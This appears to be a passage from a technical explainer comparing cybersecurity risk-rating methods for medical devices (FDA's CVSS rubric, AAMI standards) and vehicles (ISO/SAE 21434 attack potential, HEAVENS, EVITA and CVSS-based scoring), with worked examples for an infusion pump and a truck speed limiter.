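4. Is the wireless range about 10 feet or less? If so, the value is "local", and otherwise "adjacent".
5. Without a network, does the attacker have to touch the device? If so, the value is "physical", which scores lowest, and otherwise "local".

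The forged rate travels over the hospital's TCP/IP network, so the analyst stops at question 2 and chooses "network". Coley and Chase tell the analyst to ignore any hospital firewall at this stage. For the bedside service port, the analyst goes from question 1 to question 5 and chooses "physical".

A follow-up question is whether an attacker who touches the device can use an interface meant for people, such as a touchscreen or a serial port, or has to break into the case. The answer does not affect the score, but the analyst records it with the others in an *extended vector*, a string of codes that lets a hospital see how the manufacturer reached its result.

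An analyst who does not know an answer chooses the value that gives the highest score. For example, if the range of a wireless link is unknown, the analyst chooses "adjacent" instead of "local". Coley and Chase call the 10-foot limit debatable because attackers with better skills and equipment can work from farther away.

When rating attack complexity, the analyst must assume that the attacker already knows the program code and any hardcoded passwords, and can obtain any tool that automates the attack. The overall rating therefore describes a *follower*, who repeats an attack from a published method, and leaves out the effort of the *first attacker*, who had to work the method out. FDA does not explain why it rates its hardcoded-password example as moderate. Under MITRE's rules, the reason could be the need to get close to the patient, but not the difficulty of discovering the password.

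For the three impact factors, the analyst considers six kinds of data, including patient records, monitoring data and instructions for therapy, and decides whether an attacker could read, alter or block each one. The ability to change an infusion rate is a high integrity impact, which rules out the score of 5.3 for the forged rate. It also makes the double counting more direct, because the full score now includes the change in the patient's treatment and the manufacturer rates the resulting injury again under severity.

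FDA qualified the rubric as a development tool in October 2020, after pilots with four manufacturers. Qualification means FDA accepts the tool's results for a stated purpose. For this rubric, the purpose is urgent disclosure of vulnerabilities, scored with CVSS 3.0, in devices already on sale. FDA discouraged relying on it in submissions for new devices. Comparing scores before and after a fix shows only that the fix is better than no fix, and it can distract reviewers from asking whether the design as a whole is secure.

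FDA also found the rubric unsuitable for chained attacks, in which an intruder uses several vulnerabilities in turn. The intruder might use one flaw to get an ordinary account on the server that controls the pumps and another to become its administrator. The analyst scores each flaw separately, and security engineers have no accepted way to add the scores. Like the risk values for vehicles, the scores typically give only a rank, as Jason Tugman of the cyber risk company Axio noted in slides for a 2019 FDA panel on threat modeling.

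The rubric has not been updated for CVSS version 4.0. That version came out on 1 November 2023 with finer distinctions among the basic factors and a different way of calculating severity, according to *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, a notice from the US National Vulnerability Database. MITRE's web page for the rubric, by Chase and Coley, lists no edition for version 4.0, and neither does MITRE's *CVSS Rubric for Medical Devices Calculators*. A manufacturer that receives a 4.0 score from a researcher has to score the vulnerability again under 3.0 to use the qualified method.

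### Rating a device before sale

The score of 7.5 for the forged rate leaves out exploit code maturity. If the analyst includes it and enters "unproven", the score falls to 6.9, which moves the attack from high to medium. An analyst could claim the same reduction for almost any new device, because nobody has had much reason yet to write attack code for a device that is not on the market. The reduction would no longer apply once someone published an attack.

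FDA's 2026 guidance requires any exploitability rating below the worst case to hold for the product's whole life. This matters for the pump with the signature and the button, because its low rating depends on the signing key staying secret. The rule changes nothing for the unprotected pump, which already has high exploitability.

To justify that rating, the manufacturer would have to argue that nobody will extract the key in, say, 15 years of service. Under the worst-case option, it would assume the key had already been stolen. The nurse's button would then be the only remaining protection, and exploitability might rise to medium. With catastrophic severity, the risk would be uncontrolled again. The manufacturer could then limit the rate so that an overdose caused nothing worse than drowsiness. Medium exploitability with minor harm is controlled on its matrix.

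A rating that is accurate at launch may be too low for the device's last years in service, partly because suppliers stop maintaining the software inside it. FDA asks when support for each component ends. If support for the pump's operating system ended after six years, a vulnerability found in year seven might never get a patch. FDA also wants manufacturers to consider the product's whole life when deciding which risks to accept, because problems may be harder to fix once a device is on the market.

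A low exploitability rating does not justify leaving a vulnerability unfixed if it appears in the federal catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. For each known vulnerability in a software component, FDA wants the manufacturer to assess safety and security, describe the controls, and explain how it found the vulnerability.

Assuming a hostile hospital network is consistent with MITRE's instruction on firewalls. It is stricter than FDA's approach to devices already in use, where disconnecting a device from the network was enough for a risk to count as controlled temporarily. Before sale, the manufacturer can still change the design, and a hospital that buys the pump may have a poorly protected network. FDA advises planning for the least secure configuration the manufacturer expects.

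FDA also recommends that manufacturers assess how ordinary faults they have left in the software could affect security. A safety engineer might accept a bug that restarts the pump in one treatment out of 10,000. But an attacker who discovers what triggers the bug can restart the pump repeatedly, so that rate no longer predicts how often the pump will restart.

Attacks can also harm many patients at once, which the five-level severity scale does not capture. Its top level is the death of a patient, so a deadly attack on one pump gets the same rating as a deadly attack on every pump in the hospital. FDA asks manufacturers of connected devices for a "multi-patient harm view", a diagram and explanation of how the system would withstand such an attack. FDA's example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart at once, when there are too few staff to check every patient by hand. FDA says these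 risks may need a different assessment, but it does not add a level to the scale.

### What the AAMI documents add

FDA refers manufacturers to two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) for the process around the ratings. One of them, TIR57, is a technical report on the principles of security risk management. According to FDA, it describes how the security and safety assessments should feed into each other.

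SW96 is a standard, so it sets requirements, while TIR57 describes principles. AAMI calls SW96 the first consensus standard with specific requirements for managing security throughout a product's life. The scope of AAMI's *Standard for medical device security* (2023) places this work in the context of the ISO 14971 safety process. Manufacturers use the standard with TIR57 and with TIR97, a companion report on devices already on sale.

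FDA has recognized SW96, but manufacturers still need a way to determine the ratings. Todd (2024), an engineering director at the company Full Spectrum, writes that the standard defines "what" manufacturers should do.

FDA uses both AAMI documents as models for the security risk management report it wants in a submission. The manufacturer includes its methods for scoring risks before and after controls, its criteria for accepting those risks, and its conclusion about the residual risk. FDA also wants to trace each risk through the submitted documents. For the forged rate, a reviewer could start at its threat model entry, find the ratings with and without the signature and the button, and end at the test in which the pump rejected an unsigned command.

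## The attack-potential rating for vehicles

The most detailed of the three example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 scores the effort an attack would take. Engineers rate five things the attacker needs, such as time and equipment, and add up the points. The total is the *attack potential* required, so a higher total means the attack is less feasible.

### From product certification to cars

The scoring comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a methodology for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards. Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues describe attack potential in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks* as essentially the minimum effort needed to create and carry out an attack. An evaluator can attack a finished smart card and see how much effort that takes. Vehicle engineers first use the method at the concept stage, when there may be nothing to attack yet, so they have to estimate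 the effort.

EVITA, a research project funded by the European Commission that started in 2008, adapted the method to cars that exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment. Its partners included BMW, Bosch and Continental. Its researchers did treat attack potential as a probability. *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009) has a section headed "Notion of probability of occurrence of successful attack (attack potential)". Henniger and colleagues, also from EVITA, give the conversion from attack potential to probability. The last column of the table adds the level that the example in ISO/SAE 21434 now assigns to the same total.

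| Total points | Attack potential required | EVITA's attack probability | ISO/SAE 21434's attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 5 | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 4 | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | 2 | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | 1 | Very low |

Henniger and colleagues assume that someone will carry out every possible attack that promises even a small benefit. That removes motive from the rating and leaves only the probability that an attack succeeds once launched. But they link this probability to effort because fewer people can manage a harder attack, which is a reason to expect fewer attempts, not a lower success rate. A thief with rare and expensive equipment might open a certain car every time. EVITA's scale from 1 to 5 therefore mixes how many people could try an attack with how often they would succeed.

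The next step was HEAVENS, a risk assessment method that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden helped develop. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) explains that the first version used the traditional formula of likelihood times impact and estimated likelihood from attack potential. It left out elapsed time, on the argument that the other four factors already imply it. Lautenbach's doctoral thesis, *Automotive Cybersecurity* (2025), states that HEAVENS influenced ISO/SAE 21434.

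The vehicle standard replaced likelihood with feasibility but kept most of the arithmetic. Its example merges EVITA's two easiest classes and renames the rest. Engineers now use the result to make a different claim. A guide to the standard from TTVMA, a Taiwanese vehicle industry association, treats feasibility as a property of the attack path, so an engineer can defend a rating without knowing how many attackers exist.

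Lautenbach and colleagues list the new name among several changes in terminology they made to align HEAVENS with the standard. A larger change is that engineers now rate whole attack paths. In the first version of HEAVENS, they rated each combination of an asset and a threat, which was quicker but could miss how hard the asset was to reach. Despite the new name, Abouelnaga and Jakobs still write of the "likelihood" of an attack path when they explain how to determine a risk value under the standard.

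### The five factors

*Elapsed time* covers finding a vulnerability, developing an attack and carrying it out, so the score includes work that later attackers could skip. *Expertise* is the skill the attack requires. In HEAVENS, a proficient attacker can use known attacks with available tools, while an expert understands the underlying protocols and hardware well enough to create new attacks.

*Knowledge of the item* is how closely the company guards the information an attacker needs. Restricted information goes to partners under non-disclosure agreements, confidential information stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have access to strictly confidential information. *Window of opportunity* is the access the attack requires, including how long that access must last. *Equipment* ranges from tools anyone can obtain to bespoke tools, which are specially made or very expensive.

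*Automotive Hardware Attacks* gives the example values from the standard's annex:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
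| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

Totals from 0 to 13 mean high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The hardest attack the table allows scores 57.

Abouelnaga and Jakobs's survey, apparently by mistake, lists 10 points for "up to 6 months" in its account of EVITA. Henniger and colleagues give 10 points for up to three months and 17 for up to six, and the annex also has 17. An engineer who copied the survey's figure would rate some attacks as easier than they are. For example, an attack that takes a proficient attacker five months, with public information, unlimited access and specialized equipment, should score 17 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 24, which means low feasibility. With the survey's figure it would score 17, which means medium feasibility.

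### A speed limiter, from attack path to risk value

Lautenbach and colleagues demonstrate HEAVENS 2.0 on a speed limiter for commercial vehicles. A sensor reports the vehicle's speed to the tachograph, which passes it to the limiter's control unit. If the vehicle is going too fast, that unit signals the engine's control unit to slow the vehicle down. In their scenario, an attacker makes the vehicle slow down when it is within the limit.

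They find five attack paths across three threats against the engine's control unit. For a first pass, they use a shortcut instead of the points. A path gets high feasibility if an attacker can work remotely and low feasibility if it requires physical access. Where both are possible, they assume remote access.

| Threat | Attack paths and their feasibility | Feasibility of the threat | Risk value |
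|---|---|---|---|
| Forged input signals | Compromise a control unit (high); connect physically to the internal network (low) | High | 5 |
| Altered engine software | Install new software (high); manipulate the existing software (high) | High | 5 |
| Altered engine parameters | Gain extra access rights (low) | Low | 3 |

They calculate the risk value from feasibility and impact. For impact, they score each kind of damage 0, 1, 10 or 100 and weight it. Safety gets a weight of 10, and so does the fleet owner's financial loss, a category they add to the four in the standard. The driver's finances, vehicle operation and privacy each get a weight of 1.

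The safety impact is low (1), because the vehicle only slows down. The driver loses no money (0) and no privacy (0), but the vehicle may become unusable (100). The fleet owner faces a medium loss (10) if the attack spreads to many vehicles. The weighted sum is 10 × 1 + 0 + 100 + 0 + 10 × 10 = 210. Dividing by the highest possible sum, 2,300, gives 0.09, which counts as major (from 0.05 up to 0.45).

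In the HEAVENS 2.0 matrix, a threat with major impact gets a risk value of 2, 3, 4 or 5 as its feasibility rises from very low to high, which produces the values of 5 and 3 in the table. The standard's own example matrix is less strict. It gives threats with major impact values from 1 to 4, so a carmaker using it would rate the first two threats 4. Lautenbach and colleagues consider values of 1 and 2 acceptable in most projects, and they decide to reduce all three risks. Two of their security goals are for the engine's control unit to accept only authenticated input signals and to reject replayed ones.

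They recommend repeating the assessment with the full point system for the highest risks, but they don't do so in the example. The next table shows this second assessment for the forged signals, using invented levels and the annex's values.

| Factor | Compromise a control unit | Connect to the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 1 week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
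| Knowledge of the item | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 18 | 21 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Low |

The more feasible path is rated medium, so the threat is too, and the risk value falls from 5 to 4. The shortcut made the remote path look easier than it was because it ignored the expertise, time and equipment the attacker would need.

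### Several paths to one threat

Henniger and colleagues had already used the maximum rule in EVITA. They consider three ways to make a car brake without the driver's consent. Faking a braking event nearby has a probability rating of 4, corrupting the controller for the chassis and safety systems a rating of 2, and corrupting the sensors that watch the surroundings a rating of 1. The attacker's overall goal gets the highest of the three ratings, 4.

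The maximum rule suits feasibility better than it suited probability. If two independent attacks each had a 50% chance of success, an attacker who tried both would succeed 75% of the time, but the rule would still give 50%. Feasibility is rated by effort, and a second, harder way into the car does not change the least effort needed to achieve the goal.

However, the easiest path may differ between attackers. A mechanic has the car in the workshop for a day but may know little about software, while a software expert may never get near the car. If one path suits the mechanic and another suits the expert, and both are rated medium, the overall rating is still medium, even though more people can attack the car than if only one path existed.

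EVITA also rated an attack with several steps by its hardest step, which can make a long attack look too easy. Suppose an attack has two steps, and each takes an expert with specialized equipment one month, using public information and with unlimited access. Each step scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 14, so the hardest-step rule gives medium feasibility. The attacker can reuse the skills and equipment for the second step but needs another month, so an engineer who scored the whole path would enter two months for elapsed time and get 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 27, or very low feasibility.

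HEAVENS 2.0 also applies the maximum rule to impact. If a threat can lead to several kinds of damage, Lautenbach and colleagues combine the most feasible path with the worst damage to avoid underestimating the risk. This can overestimate the risk when the most feasible path does not lead to the worst damage. For example, an easy path to moderate damage and a low-feasibility path to severe damage each have a risk value of 4 in their matrix, but combining the easy path with the severe damage gives a 5. Rating each damage scenario separately, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, avoids this only if the engineer also tracks which paths lead to which damage.

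*Automotive Hardware Attacks* offers a way to compare some paths without using the points. One path *dominates* another if it can cause at least as much damage and requires no more of any of the five factors. In the speed limiter example, neither path dominates, because compromising a control unit takes more time and skill, but connecting to the network has a more difficult window of opportunity. Their order therefore depends on how many points the annex gives for each factor. If connecting to the network also had an easy window, it would dominate and be at least as feasible under any point values that rise with difficulty.

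Dominance also helps engineers decide what to fix first. If an attacker can read a secret key through an open debug port (a connection for testing the electronics), a laboratory attack on the same key adds nothing to the risk. Once the carmaker closes the port, the laboratory attack may become the easiest path left, so engineers must reassess it.

### What the addition assumes

Adding the points treats a point as the same amount of difficulty whichever factor it comes from. An attack that needs an expert with strictly confidential documents scores 6 + 11 = 17 if every other factor scores 0. So does an attack that any layman could carry out in five months with public information and household tools. Both are rated medium, but a carmaker would want to respond to them differently, because the second takes only time, while the first becomes much easier if the documents leak. An employee who already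 has the documents has also met the requirement that accounts for 11 of the first attack's 17 points.

Adding the points would be exactly right if each point cut the number of capable attackers by the same proportion, and if meeting one requirement didn't affect the likelihood of meeting another. The second condition clearly fails, because experts are more likely than other people to own specialized equipment. An attack that requires both expertise and equipment therefore excludes fewer people than the sum implies.

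Henniger and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are not independent, because expertise or equipment can substitute for time. The score therefore depends on which attacker the engineer imagines. Suppose an attack requires only public information and the attacker has unlimited access. A proficient attacker with standard tools might need two months, which scores 17 for time and 3 for expertise. The total of 20 means low feasibility. An expert with specialized equipment might need only a week, which scores 1 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total of 11 means high feasibility. Attack potential is the minimum effort required, so 11 is the right score, and an engineer who considers only the first plausible attacker can overestimate the attack's difficulty.

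Elapsed time causes the largest distortion. Moving from the "up to one month" level to the "up to six months" level adds 13 points, which is more than the full range of any other factor. Elapsed time is also the only factor that can rule out a high rating by itself. An attack that takes more than a month can never be rated high, even if every other factor scores zero.

The other four factors have four levels each, which makes 256 combinations. The next table shows how many combinations fall into each feasibility level for a given elapsed time. The middle row uses EVITA's value of 10 for up to three months, an elapsed-time level that the annex leaves out.

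| Elapsed time | High | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month (4 points) | 28 | 65 | 67 | 96 |
| Up to 3 months (10 points, EVITA only) | 4 | 24 | 53 | 175 |
| Up to 6 months (17 points) | 0 | 2 | 17 | 237 |

The other factors matter little once an attack takes more than a month. Of the combinations above a month, 93% are rated very low, compared with 38% for attacks that take up to a month. The combinations are not equally common in practice, so the counts do not predict how many real attacks would get each rating.

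The same attack can get a different rating because the annex drops EVITA's three-month level. Henniger and colleagues estimated that taking full control of the operating system in a car's head unit, which runs the display and navigation, would require up to three months, a proficient attacker, public information, a moderate window and specialized equipment. The total was 10 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 21 points, which would now be low feasibility. The annex gives 17 points instead of 10 for the same time, which raises the total to 28 and lowers the feasibility to very low.

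The jump also affects the speed limiter. Few engineers could say in the concept phase whether compromising a control unit would take four weeks or five, but choosing five raises the attack's total from 18 to 31 and lowers its feasibility from medium to very low, skipping low. Connecting to the internal network, with a total of 21, then becomes the easiest path, so the threat's risk value falls from 4 to 3. If the carmaker also prevents that attack, the value falls to 2, which Lautenbach and colleagues would usually accept.

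HEAVENS avoids the jump because it does not score time. Version 2.0 gives each of the other four factors 0 to 3 points, with 3 for the easiest level, and divides the sum by 12. A result of at least 0.80 is high, at least 0.60 medium and at least 0.30 low. Compromising the control unit scores 1 point for requiring an expert and 2 points each for restricted information, a large window and specialized equipment. The result, 7/12 or 0.58, is low whether the attack takes four weeks or five. The disadvantage is that an attack lasting two years would get the same rating unless the engineers had also raised one of the other factors.

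A different set of points would not remove every problem, because the method would still reduce five requirements to one number. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* cites Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort. A carmaker can keep some of the lost information by recording the five levels next to the total, which would show whether an attack is hard because it takes months or because it depends on a secret document.

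### The window of opportunity

Practitioners have complained most about the window of opportunity. Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) wrote *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* after their first months of using the standard at a company that supplies parts directly to carmakers. They describe limits to how realistic and consistent the feasibility ratings are. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, they found that attack-potential ratings were inconsistent and often unrealistic, and that analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently from one another.

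In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's account of EVITA, the points for window of opportunity depend on how long the attacker needs access and how many targets the attacker has to reach. The window is rated easy if the attack needs up to a day of access and up to ten targets. In HEAVENS, the window is smallest when the attacker has to do complex disassembly of vehicle parts.

Suppose an attack requires an hour with one car and a complicated disassembly. Its window of opportunity is easy by the first description (1 point in the annex) and the worst possible by the second (10 points). If the other four factors add up to 11, the total is either 12 or 21, so the same attack's feasibility could be rated high or low.

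Greiner and colleagues propose modified scales, more specific interpretations of the standard and additions to the examples in its annex. Their evidence is their experience as a supplier. Suppliers have a particular interest in consistent ratings because they have to exchange risk assessments with their customers, and different carmakers could rate the same part differently.

Sandberg, Bokesand and Thorsson had found a similar problem with HEAVENS in 2018. As Lautenbach and colleagues report, unclear guidance led to long discussions, and different groups interpreted the same factor in different ways. Sandberg and his co-authors proposed splitting the window in two. *Access means* is how close the attacker has to get, and *exposure time* is how often the attacker has a chance. The engineers choose a level for each and look up the result in a grid, which HEAVENS 2.0 adopts:

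| What the attacker has to do | Rare exposure | Sporadic exposure | Frequent exposure | Unlimited exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a component apart | Small | Small | Small | Small |
| Reach a component inside the body | Small | Small | Small | Medium |
| Touch the vehicle without disassembly | Small | Small | Medium | Large |
| Be near the vehicle | Small | Medium | Large | Large |
| Work from anywhere | Medium | Large | Unlimited | Unlimited |

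A rare exposure is a single moment that the attacker cannot trigger, such as when a part is programmed in the factory. Exposure is unlimited if the function is always active or the attacker can activate it. Someone nearby can attack an always-on Bluetooth receiver at any time, so its window is large. If the receiver accepted connections only during a sporadic start-up event, the window would be medium.

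The grid replaces one vague question with two more specific ones, so analysts can at least see where they disagree. Lautenbach and colleagues expect it to shorten discussions and make results more consistent. Their speed limiter example does not test this, because it uses the shortcut of remote or physical access instead of the grid.

*WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing expert opinion about the window of opportunity with a computer simulation. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, one of its objections is that this factor does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. The HEAVENS grid includes this distinction as an input but does not always preserve it in the result. For example, a diagnostic socket that is always available inside the car and a Bluetooth receiver that is always active both have a large window.

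The case study in *WOLVES* models one attacker and one target connected by Bluetooth, in two scenarios on different UK motorways. Bluetooth has a short range, so the attacker can attack the car only while the two vehicles are close together. Kamtam and colleagues use the simulation to estimate the probability that an attack succeeds.

This reintroduces probability into a method that had excluded it, but in a part of the problem where it is easier to justify. How long two vehicles stay within range depends on traffic, speed and distance, which researchers can measure without knowing what an attacker wants. The simulation helps less when the attacker can influence that window, for instance by following the target. A case with one simulated attacker and one target can show that the method produces a figure, but not that analysts using it would agree more often.

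Carmakers do not have to adopt any of these remedies, because the standard leaves the method to them. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against the standard, say it is challenging to judge whether the many approaches they encounter are adequate. Two suppliers can therefore both report "medium" after using different factors, points and definitions of the window of opportunity, so a carmaker has to ask for their calculations before it can compare the ratings.

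## The CVSS-based and attack-vector ratings, and where the three methods disagree

To score attack potential, an engineer has to estimate the attacker's time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment. The other two example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 need less information. The attack-vector method considers only how close the attacker has to get, and the CVSS-based method combines that with three more factors from CVSS.

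### Rating an attack by distance

In the attack-vector method, the engineer chooses one of the four CVSS vectors, and each has a fixed rating.

| Attack vector | What the attacker needs | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A connection that works from anywhere, such as the internet | High |
| Adjacent | A place within radio range or on the same local network | Medium |
| Local | A way to act on the system itself, such as software already running on it | Low |
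| Physical | Contact with the component | Very low |

Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe the principle in terms of logical and physical distance, where the more remotely an attacker can work, the more feasible the attack is. A remote attacker can try thousands of cars, whereas a thief who has to open a control unit needs time alone with each one.

The method suits early design because engineers decide on a component's connections before most other details. A block diagram of a planned control unit shows whether it will have a cellular modem or a Bluetooth receiver, which is enough to choose an attack vector. It does not show how long an attack would take or what equipment it would need. Breier and Hou point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that both depend on the finished implementation.

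The attack-vector method becomes less useful later in development. Suppose engineers protect the cellular connection with strong authentication. The attacker is still remote, so the feasibility rating stays high, and it would fall only if the engineers removed the connection. A carmaker can therefore use the method to find the interfaces that need protection, but not to show that the protection has reduced the risk.

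### The CVSS formula

The CVSS-based method adds attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. Engineers leave out the CVSS factors for consequences because they rate impact separately. Each choice has a weight, and the weights multiply to give the exploitability value E:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

| Factor | Choices and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (V) | Network 0.85; adjacent 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
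| Attack complexity (C) | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (P) | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction (U) | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

These privilege weights apply when the attack affects only the vulnerable component. When the effects spread beyond that component, CVSS assigns higher weights to low and high privileges.

Bergler (2023), whose data model follows the annex to the standard, lists the thresholds. Feasibility is high if E is between 2.96 and 3.89, medium from 2.00 to 2.95, low from 1.06 to 1.99, and very low from 0.12 to 1.05. These thresholds divide the range of E into four nearly equal parts.

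For example, an attacker might compromise a truck's control unit over the network, with no existing access and no help from the driver, but only under special circumstances. E is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22, which means medium feasibility. If the attack didn't require special circumstances, E would be 3.89, or high feasibility. If it required both special circumstances and a careless click by the driver, E would be 1.62, or low feasibility.

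The four factors allow 48 combinations. The next table counts how many fall into each level.

| Attack vector | Highest possible E | High | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 3.89 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Adjacent | 2.84 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Local | 2.52 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Physical | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The CVSS-based formula gives a high rating to only one combination, a network attack with low complexity that needs no privileges and no user interaction. More than half of the combinations are rated very low, because multiplying several weights below 1 puts most results near the bottom of the range. The CVSS-based rating is usually the same as or lower than the attack-vector rating, but an easy local attack is rated medium by the formula and low by its vector.

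Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, see the main advantage of CVSS as its common use in vulnerability databases. A supplier that learns of a published flaw in its software can often look up the four values. The formula is also easy to automate. Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022), in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, present a tool that assembles attack paths from a model of the vehicle, which can be an early design with details missing. They describe the formula as one way to rate those paths.

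### Why every physical attack is rated very low

The bottom row of the table follows from the weights. A physical vector sets V to 0.20. The other three weights are largest when the attack is simple and needs no privileges or user interaction, and their product is then 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.556. E is therefore at most 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91, which falls in the very low level because that level extends up to 1.05. With a physical weight of 0.24, the easiest physical attacks would be rated low.

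The product's own resistance does not change the rating. Breier and Hou compare an open debug port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet with a key inside a secure chip that a laboratory has evaluated. The port and the chip both get a very low rating under the CVSS-based and attack-vector methods. In the standard's example matrix, a very low rating gives a risk value of 1 for moderate or major impact and 2 for severe impact. In Breier and Hou's experience, carmakers commonly act on values of 3 and above, so they would leave the port open.

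Another of the standard's examples has the same effect. It uses impact and attack vector to choose a *cybersecurity assurance level*, which sets how rigorously engineers develop and test a component. For a given impact, physical attacks get the lowest assurance level of any attack vector, so components whose resistance nobody has checked also get the least rigorous testing. UNECE's list of threats for R155 includes stolen cryptographic keys and debug ports left over from development, but a carmaker could consider these threats, rate them very low and take no further action.

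A low rating is reasonable if the harm ends with the car the attacker touched. But a truck owner who wants to defeat the speed limiter has unlimited access to the truck. Another attacker can buy a spare control unit, extract a secret from it in a laboratory and use that secret against every vehicle that shares it. An engineer could rate the later attack separately, perhaps as an adjacent attack by radio, but only by assuming that somebody has already extracted the secret.

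Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components from 2008 to 2025, all of which required physical access. In eight, the researchers obtained firmware or a secret shared across vehicles, or defeated a protection that other protections relied on. In two of those eight, a key they obtained let them clone a car's remote control after intercepting one or two radio messages. These studies show that a very low rating can be wrong, but not how often such attacks work, because Breier and Hou chose them for having succeeded.

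### One attack with four ratings

The attack-potential method has no such cap. Breier and Hou used all three methods to rate four attacks on hardware without specific countermeasures. Attack A uses a debug port that the manufacturer left open, and the other three must overcome some protection. The table gives the CVSS-based E and the attack-potential totals in brackets.

| Method and attacker | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D |
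|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| CVSS | Very low (0.91) | Very low (0.52) | Very low (0.52) | Very low (0.52) |
| Attack potential, first attacker with unlimited access | High (4) | Medium (14) | Medium (14) | Very low (27) |
| Attack potential, follower with unlimited access | High (3) | High (8) | High (8) | High (11) |
| Attack potential, follower in a workshop | High (7) | High (12) | High (12) | Medium (15) |
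| Attack potential, follower without permission | High (13) | Medium (18) | Medium (18) | Low (21) |

The methods disagree most about attack A, the easiest of the four. An attacker needs only some skill and standard tools, so the required attack potential is close to zero and the attack-potential method rates the attack's feasibility as high. The other two methods rate it at the bottom of the scale.

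The attack-potential method alone gives attack D every possible rating. The first attacker needs up to six months to work out the attack (17 points), expert skill (6) and specialized equipment (4), for a total of 27. A follower who has the published procedure needs the same skill and equipment but only up to a week (1), for a total of 11.

The other two totals depend on access. The follower with 11 points owns the vehicle or has bought a spare part. A workshop employee has the vehicle for hours or days, which is a moderate window of opportunity and adds 4 points. Someone who has to remove and reinstall the part unnoticed has a difficult window, which adds 10. For a major impact, the risk value is 1 for the first attacker and 4, 3 and 2 for the three followers, in that order, although the hardware is the same in every case.

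Breier and Hou based these totals on their reading of published attacks, and other analysts could choose different levels. If an analyst thought the first attacker needed only a month for attack D, the total would be 14 and the rating medium. Attack D also totals 14 under the version of the time scale that Röttgermann and colleagues list, where six months scores 4 points. They may have worked from a draft of the standard, because they place the scale in annex I, whereas the published standard has the method in annex G.

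### Devising an attack and repeating it

ISO/SAE 21434 does not specify whether to rate the first attacker or a follower. Engineers judge elapsed time by what experts know at the time of the rating. For an attacker with unlimited access, the right total for attack D falls from 27 the day before someone publishes the attack to 11 the day after.

Evaluators of smart cards score the two kinds of effort separately. In the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), *identification* is the effort of demonstrating the attack, and *exploitation* is the effort of using it later, for instance once a script is on the internet. Organizations that rely on card certificates need both figures to manage their own risks. Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which the attacker extracts a secret key from a secure chip:

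| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

Evaluators then add the two totals, because the complete attack includes both phases, and get 26. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, lists a sum of 25 to 30 as meaning that the product resists attackers with moderate attack potential. About two-thirds of the 26 points come from work that only the first attacker has to do.

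Adding the phases makes sense if the main concern is whether anyone will develop the attack while the card is in use. Payment cards expire after a few years, and a bank can replace them sooner. Vehicles can stay on the road for well over a decade, so followers have much longer to use a published method. Breier and Hou therefore propose rating a hardware attack only for the follower, unless evidence shows that each new attacker has to repeat the difficult preparation on every unit. They also recommend rating the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the damage.

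### No credit for unproven resistance

A follower's rating still depends on how well the hardware resists attack, which a carmaker often does not know. Breier and Hou argue that a rating of "very low" implies strong resistance, even if no one has tested it. Under their rule, until the carmaker has the right kind of evidence of resistance, it must use the follower's figures from their comparison, as if the hardware had no specific countermeasures.

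The evidence required depends on the impact and on how far the attack reaches.

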